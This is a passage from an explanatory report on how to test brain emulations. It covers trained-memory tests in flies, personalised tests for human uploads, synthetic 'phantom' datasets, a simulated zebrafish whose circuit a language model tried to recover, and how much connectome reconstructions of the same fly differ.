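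The team also tested 15 pathways with known effects on behaviour, without the simulated body or its turning rule. Seven met criteria the team had written in advance. Two of those seven were steering pathways whose signals would have turned the simulated fly the wrong way.

The simulated flies found the odours even though their brain activity was unrealistic. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10 percent of the Kenyon cells, the most numerous neurons in the mushroom body. In the model, each test odour activated 68 percent, and almost as many stayed active with no odour present. A comparison with recorded activity would have revealed the difference immediately.

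The experiments on learning show how a behavioural test can mislead without the right control. Minnick and colleagues let a simulated dopamine signal, representing punishment, weaken certain synapses while the flies smelled an odour. All 20 flies reached the source of the odour before this training and none did afterwards, which looks like learned avoidance. But none of the 20 flies reached the source after receiving the dopamine signal without the odour either, so the model had not linked the odour to the punishment. It did so only after the team cut the strength of one class of synapses in the smell pathway to 15 percent. After that change, all 20 flies given the signal alone reached the source, and none of the 20 given both the signal and the odour did.

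### Training an animal before the scan

Any healthy fly walks, feeds and follows odours, so testing for these behaviours could not identify an individual. The Carboncopies Foundation argues that a model without the memories of a particular animal is only a generic model. Training an animal before the scan, as Sandberg and Bostrom suggest for the first emulations of insects or snails, creates a specific memory to test for. The experimenter chooses what the animal learns, and so knows how a faithful emulation should respond. Neither the typical wiring of the species nor a pre-trained body can produce that learned response.

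Suppose an experimenter trains ten flies and flips a coin for each one to decide which of two odours it will learn to avoid. Other researchers scan the flies, build the emulations and note which odour each emulation avoids, without knowing how the coins fell. An emulation that has kept nothing of the training has a one in two chance of avoiding the correct odour, so all ten will be right by chance only once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts. A natural dislike of one odour doesn't improve the odds, because the coin decides which odour is correct. Coin flips are also better than training exactly five flies on each odour, because researchers who knew about the even split could guess all ten correctly once in 252 attempts.

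Requiring a perfect score may be too strict. If real flies show their training 90 percent of the time, ten perfect emulations tested once each would all answer correctly in only 35 percent of experiments. A better design might test 20 emulations and require at least 15 correct answers. Perfect emulations would then pass about 99 percent of the time, and emulations without the memory would pass about 2 percent of the time.

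Before the test, the builders would also have to choose the rules that connect brain and body, and they would have to use the same rules for every fly. Otherwise they could read the memory from the scan and write it into the rules by hand, and the test would show only that the scan contains the memory.

Current fly models might fail for a simpler reason. In a simulation by Minnick and colleagues, training reduced the average strength of the affected connections from 0.513 to 0.138 millivolts without changing the number of synapses. If real flies learn the same way, a model whose connection strengths are inferred from synapse counts, as theirs are, would lack the memory from the start.

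Nobody appears to have done the trained-response test yet. Minnick and colleagues trained their model after the scan, which tests whether it can learn rather than whether it remembers.

### Tests for people

In Sandberg and Bostrom's personalised Turing test, testers would have to question the person beforehand, seal the answers and put the same questions to the emulation later, because the original brain would be gone by then. Questioning the person twice, some weeks apart, would help because people don't always give the same answers, and the amount of disagreement shows how well a perfect emulation could be expected to do.

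To catch an imitation like the diary-trained language model, the judges should ask about events that the person remembers but nobody wrote down. They also need to make many judgements. Someone guessing at random 100 times will usually be right between 40 and 60 times, so after 100 judgements, the results of a judge who can recognise the emulation 55 percent of the time would probably look like guessing.

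Linssen and Koene recommend a wide set of standard psychological tests alongside questions about personal memories and professional skills. In the Stroop test, for example, a person sees the word "red" printed in green and has to name the colour of the ink. In an N-back test, the person watches a series of letters and responds when one matches the letter shown a set number of steps earlier. The emulation should score the same as the person, so a better score also counts as an error.

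Weaknesses such as dyslexia can be especially good evidence of faithfulness, since training a model to perform well would tend to remove them. They lose this value if the builders know about them and train the model to reproduce them, so testers should hold back some of the person's results, just as they hold back recordings of neural activity. People who do well on one cognitive test also tend to do well on others, so ten such tests identify a person much less precisely than ten unrelated memories would.

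Linssen and Koene want testers to check that each test gives consistent results, for instance by comparing scores on its two halves. They expect that losing a biological body would change someone's personality, desires and goals, so they suggest testing the emulation directly after the upload, before such changes become hard to distinguish from errors in the model.

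## How can the tests be checked when the true circuit is unknown?

Nobody fully knows an animal's circuit, so when a model matches the animal's activity or behaviour, testers can't look up whether it uses the right mechanism. They can still try their tests on a simulated brain with a known circuit and see whether the tests reject models with the wrong mechanism. They can also reconstruct the same real brain more than once and see how much the result changes.

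### Different circuits, same activity

Suppose a neuron's output is a weighted sum of two inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the inputs always fire together. One model has weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another has 0.1 and 0.9. When both inputs equal 1, both models predict an output of 1. Longer recordings and held-out data from the same conditions can't distinguish the models, because the output depends only on the sum of the weights as long as x₁ = x₂. If an experimenter silences the first input and the second still equals 1, the first model predicts 0.1 and the second predicts 0.9, so one perturbation is enough to tell them apart.

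The same ambiguity appears in more realistic circuits. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. The model has three cells, which fire bursts in sequence. The versions differed in the strengths of their synapses and the properties of their neurons, and widely different combinations produced virtually indistinguishable activity. They suggest that the circuits of real animals may vary a great deal too, although their result comes from models.

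A follow-up, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, tested 100 versions of this circuit that had different parameters but similar output. The rhythm tolerated changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own electrical properties. This complicates building an emulation from a connectome, which maps the synapses but doesn't directly measure those electrical properties. A connectome also doesn't directly show how strong a connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. The review *Connectomes* therefore calls a simulation built from one "a twin of the wiring" rather than of the living brain.

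Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) found that, on a single wiring diagram, many settings of the parameters that the wiring does not determine can produce the same target activity, according to Yad and Nabila's summary in *Reconstruction Differences Rival Individual Differences in the Fly Compass Connectome* (2026). *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* reports, in a summary of theoretical work, that recordings from a small subset of the neurons can resolve this ambiguity.

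A chain of two neurons shows how recording one neuron can reveal what another does. If the first neuron doubles its input and the second triples what it receives, the output is six times the input. Swapping the two factors leaves the wiring and the output unchanged. Recording the first neuron shows which factor it has, and the second factor then follows from the output. This is encouraging for emulation because even whole-brain recordings of small animals miss some neurons, but the inference depends on having the right wiring diagram.

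### Virtual brain tissue

Sandberg and Bostrom propose testing reconstruction methods on synthetic brain data, which they call "phantom datasets". A program would generate a virtual piece of brain, and researchers would see how much of its network they could recover. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest, for example, growing neurons in NETMORPH, a simulator of how nerve cells extend their branches, and cutting the result into virtual slices. They also propose a "gold standard" model for learning which details an emulation can leave out. Modellers would start with the most detailed simulation possible, simplify it and note when its behaviour noticeably changes.

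The known system can be something other than a brain. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) cites two earlier examples. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience analyses to a microprocessor and showed that they can fail to reveal how it processes information. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) used artificial neural networks as the ground truth and found that a model can predict a network's responses well without sharing its mechanism.

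The Carboncopies Foundation is developing phantom datasets into a public competition. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *The Brain Emulation Challenge*, it took its inspiration from ImageNet, a collection of labelled images that gave researchers in computer vision a common target. Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. An extended version of NETMORPH grows neurons and marks places where synapses could form.
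2. The organisers' software selects and tunes synapses until the circuit performs a particular function, which they keep secret.
3. Virtual instruments produce electron microscope images, electrode recordings and calcium imaging, including noise and artefacts.
4. Entrants receive only these data and try to build a working model of the circuit.

The main score depends on whether the entrant's model performs the hidden function. Secondary scores compare the model's activity and structure with those of the original. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *Meaningful operations in core neuronal circuits*, entrants will receive a list of every change needed to turn their wiring into the true wiring. No one could provide such a list for a real brain.

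As with any behavioural test, a circuit can score well on function without matching the original's structure. One of the public practice circuits has seven neurons and spikes when exactly one of its two inputs spikes. Someone who knew this could write a standard circuit for the task without looking at the data and get full marks for function. Keeping the real tasks secret partly guards against this, and the structural score would expose it.

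The competition has not yet produced evidence about any method. Carboncopies Foundation's *Challenge Level 1* lists the first dataset as not yet available, and the foundation doesn't appear to have published any entrants' results. Level 1 will also be far simpler than real tissue, with very few neurons, only two easily distinguished neuron types, no branching dendrites, no other cells or blood vessels, and at most one synapse between any two neurons.

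### A simulated zebrafish

Lueckmann and colleagues already have results from simZFish, a simulated zebrafish larva. It has a body, two cameras for eyes and a circuit for the optomotor response, the reflex that makes a fish turn and swim to follow moving surroundings. The model covers 36 units of the circuit: eight that respond to motion, 24 that combine signals from both eyes, and four that control swimming and turning.

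The fish saw four displays of drifting stripes, one for each combination of outward or inward motion in the left and right eyes. Lueckmann and colleagues used three of the displays for fitting and held back the fourth. The fitting data therefore included both directions of motion for each eye, and only the combination in the fourth display was new.

A language model wrote and repeatedly revised programs to predict the activity, using the same method as one of the AI systems that matched the best forecasts of real zebrafish activity. Each program received the circuit's previous state, the visual input and whether the fish was swimming. It then predicted 256 one-millisecond steps, using its own prediction at each step to make the next. The researchers ran one search without constraints and another in which they specified which connections exist, but not their strengths or whether they excite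 or inhibit. Both searches favoured programs with low error on the familiar displays.

For each search, the table gives the results for the best-scoring model and the median of the 50 best. Activity runs from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.14 is 14 percent of the full range.

| | Best, unconstrained | Best, constrained | Median, unconstrained | Median, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, familiar displays | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.00004 |
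| Error, new display | 0.13995 | 0.00027 | 0.00833 | 0.00030 |
| Mismatch in connections | 8.33 | 0.26 | 7.58 | 0.34 |

The best unconstrained model was nearly perfect on familiar displays, but its error was almost 3,000 times larger on the new one. A tester who had only the first result would have had no reason to suspect the model. It did unusually badly on the new display, however. The median error there was about 28 times smaller for constrained models than for unconstrained ones, while the difference between the best model of each kind was about 500 times.

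The last row comes from a perturbation test in which the true circuit was known. The researchers nudged each unit, measured the effect on every unit one step later, and compared these effects with those in the true circuit. The 24 middle units are not connected to each other in the true circuit, but the best unconstrained model had learned connections among them and used these as a memory in place of the visual input. The best constrained model recovered which inputs to these units excite and which inhibit, along with their relative strengths.

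Lueckmann and colleagues treat a low error under new conditions as strong evidence of the right mechanism. Their medians suggest that this depends on how low the error is. The typical unconstrained model was off by less than 1 percent of the full range on the new display, an error many testers would accept. But its connections were almost as wrong as those of the best-scoring model. However, the researchers nudged the units with the visual input switched off and all units equally active. A swimming fish may never enter such a state, so some of the mismatch might not affect its normal behaviour.

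The constrained search also used more information than a connectome would provide. The researchers told the language model how to divide the units into groups, which visual input drives each unit in the first group, and that the middle units keep no memory of their own past activity. With a real fish, researchers would have to work out much of this first.

### When a correct model fails

A test can also reject the right model. When Lueckmann and colleagues used the true circuit to forecast from past activity alone, without the visual input, it did worse than a baseline that repeated each unit's last value. In the circuit's equations, each of the first eight units moves 1 percent of the way towards its current input at every step while the fish is not swimming. With the input set to zero, only 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8 percent, of a unit's activity remains after 256 steps. In the simulated fish,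 the moving stripes kept the units active, so assuming no change gave a better forecast. When the researchers restored the visual input, the true circuit's error fell to the limit of numerical precision.

A benchmark that omits an important input can therefore rank a wrong model above the right one. Real recordings always omit some inputs, such as smells, sounds and signals from unrecorded neurons. For benchmarks like the one based on real zebrafish recordings, Lueckmann and colleagues propose using the connectome to identify the sensory neurons. Models would then be given the activity of those neurons and predict the activity of neurons further along.

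Chaos can cause the same kind of failure. Yu and Huang (2025), in *Network reconstruction may not mean dynamics prediction*, trained a second network on the activity of an artificial network of 200 neurons to recover the first network's connection strengths. When the first network was chaotic, the second recovered the strengths almost exactly, but its forecasts from the same starting state soon went wrong, at unpredictable times that differed between neurons. A tester who scored only long forecasts would have rejected a nearly perfect reconstruction. Many short forecasts, each starting from the recorded state, would have been a fairer test.

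### What a simulated brain leaves out

A simulated brain contains only what its makers put in, which limits what synthetic data can test. If they leave out neuropeptides, a reconstruction method that ignores neuropeptides can still get a perfect score. Researchers learned how much these signals matter in the worm by stimulating real neurons, and a simulation without neuropeptides could not have shown this.

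The simulated zebrafish may also have been easy to recover because of its mathematical form. At each step, many of its units mix their previous value with a target value, which comes from an S-shaped function of their inputs. The best constrained model uses the same kind of rule, which is standard in artificial neural networks, so a language model was likely to try it. Real neurons may not follow such a familiar rule. The researchers could also observe every unit without noise, and they leave noisy and incomplete recordings to future work.

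Carboncopies Foundation accepts much of the objection. It says it doesn't know that its assumptions about how neurons encode information are correct, and it thinks some are almost certainly wrong or incomplete. It suggests thinking of the synthetic data as coming from a newly discovered species, related to known ones but with some unexpected differences. A good method should cope with those differences, since real brains will have unexpected features too.

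This is a reasonable defence of the data as a screening test, because a method that can't recover a small, clean circuit is unlikely to recover a large, messy one. Success is much weaker evidence than failure, since the real brain may differ from the test circuit in a way that makes the method fail. The organisers could make success stronger evidence by adding features without telling the entrants. They currently plan to describe the features that each level includes and excludes, which helps entrants find their mistakes but leaves no features hidden.

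The rest of the evidence has to come from real animals. *The state of brain emulation report 2025 launched* calls for wiring and activity data from each of several animals, as the ground truth for methods that predict neurons' function from their structure. These data would show what a method should have predicted. Unlike a simulation, they would not include a full list of causes, so perturbation tests in the animal would still be necessary.

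### Reconstructing the same fly twice

Yad and Nabila examined whether the wiring itself is right, a problem that arises before anyone runs a model. They studied the fruit fly's compass, a circuit of a little over 400 neurons in which a patch of activity moves around a ring as the fly turns, tracking its heading. They compared nine versions of the wiring. Four came from different flies. The other five were alternative versions of the wiring from three of those flies, each differing in one processing step: how the software detects synapses, how it filters out weak connections, or how much proofreading people had done.

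To compare two versions, Yad and Nabila calculated how the strength of each type of connection is spread over the angles between neurons on the ring. The distance between the versions is 0 if these spreads are the same and 1 if they don't overlap.

| Comparison | Distance |
|---|---|
| Same fly, different filtering | 0.022–0.038 |
| Same fly, different synapse detector | 0.084–0.090 |
| Same fly, earlier proofreading | 0.000 in one fly, 0.104 in another |
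| Different flies | 0.108–0.212 |

Changing the detector changed the measured wiring by 78 to 83 percent of the smallest distance between two flies, and by about 40 percent of the largest. On three other measures of distance, the first figure ranged from 56 to 115 percent. But most of the flies also went through different imaging and processing, so the distances between them include some reconstruction error. Nobody knows how much of the 0.108 distance between flies is biological.

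This matters for the comparison with other brains at Sandberg and Bostrom's level 5. An emulation is certain to pass if its error is less than half the distance to the nearest other brain. If the nearest fly is 0.108 away, the wiring error must be less than 0.054. The two detectors gave results at least 0.084 apart, so even if the truth lies halfway between them, each is wrong by at least 0.042. That is over three quarters of the allowed error, before the modeller has chosen any equations. If one detector is right, the other is wrong by at least 0.084, which is over the limit.

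A team that claims to have emulated an individual fly should reconstruct its brain at least twice, using different software, and show that the two reconstructions are more similar to each other than to those of any other fly processed in the same ways. Both can be made from one scan, which matters because scanning destroys the brain. The comparison would miss mistakes that both programs make, which can happen because they work from the same images.

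Yad and Nabila also trained networks based on the wiring of each of the four flies to remember a heading after a cue disappeared. Of the 40 networks, 36 learned the task, with average errors between 0.3 and 1.6 degrees, compared with 90 for guessing. But when the researchers changed all the connection strengths by 1 percent in a sample of the networks, the errors rose to between 10 and 28 degrees.

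The models were this fragile because holding a memory without input takes precise tuning. In a simplified example, a network multiplies a stored value by λ at each step. If λ is 1, the value never changes. If λ is 0.99, only 67 percent of it remains after 40 steps, and if λ is 1.01, it grows by 49 percent. Training had brought the models' equivalent of λ very close to 1, and a small change to the weights moved it away.

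When the researchers transferred the trained parameters to another fly's wiring, 101 of 108 attempts had errors above 80 degrees. Models trained on one fly also failed on a differently filtered version of the same fly's wiring, with errors of 13 to 74 degrees, even though the two versions were only 0.022 apart. Failure on another fly's wiring therefore doesn't by itself show that a model captured something individual. Yad and Nabila attribute the failures to fragile training rather than to incompatible flies.

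They then trained sturdier models by adding noise, and readjusted about 30 values in each model, one for each cell type, after a transfer. The typical error fell to 8 degrees after a change of filtering, but it was still 61 degrees after a change of detector and 57 after a change of fly, and those two did not differ significantly. So a model's failure on another fly's wiring is evidence of individuality only if the model also works on a second reconstruction of its own fly. At the level used in these transfers, the noise also raised the typical error on a model's own wiring from 0.6 to about 12 degrees.

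The study covers one circuit in four flies and compares detectors in only one fly. One detector is several years older than the other, so the gap between their results may overstate the error of current software. The models performed only one task, which involved no turning, and Yad and Nabila note that spiking models or models fitted to recorded activity might be less fragile. The compass may also be unusually sensitive, because few circuits have to hold a precise value with no input. Researchers could use existing reconstructions to test whether a circuit that responds directly to the senses, such as the one for feeding, is equally sensitive to the choice of detector.
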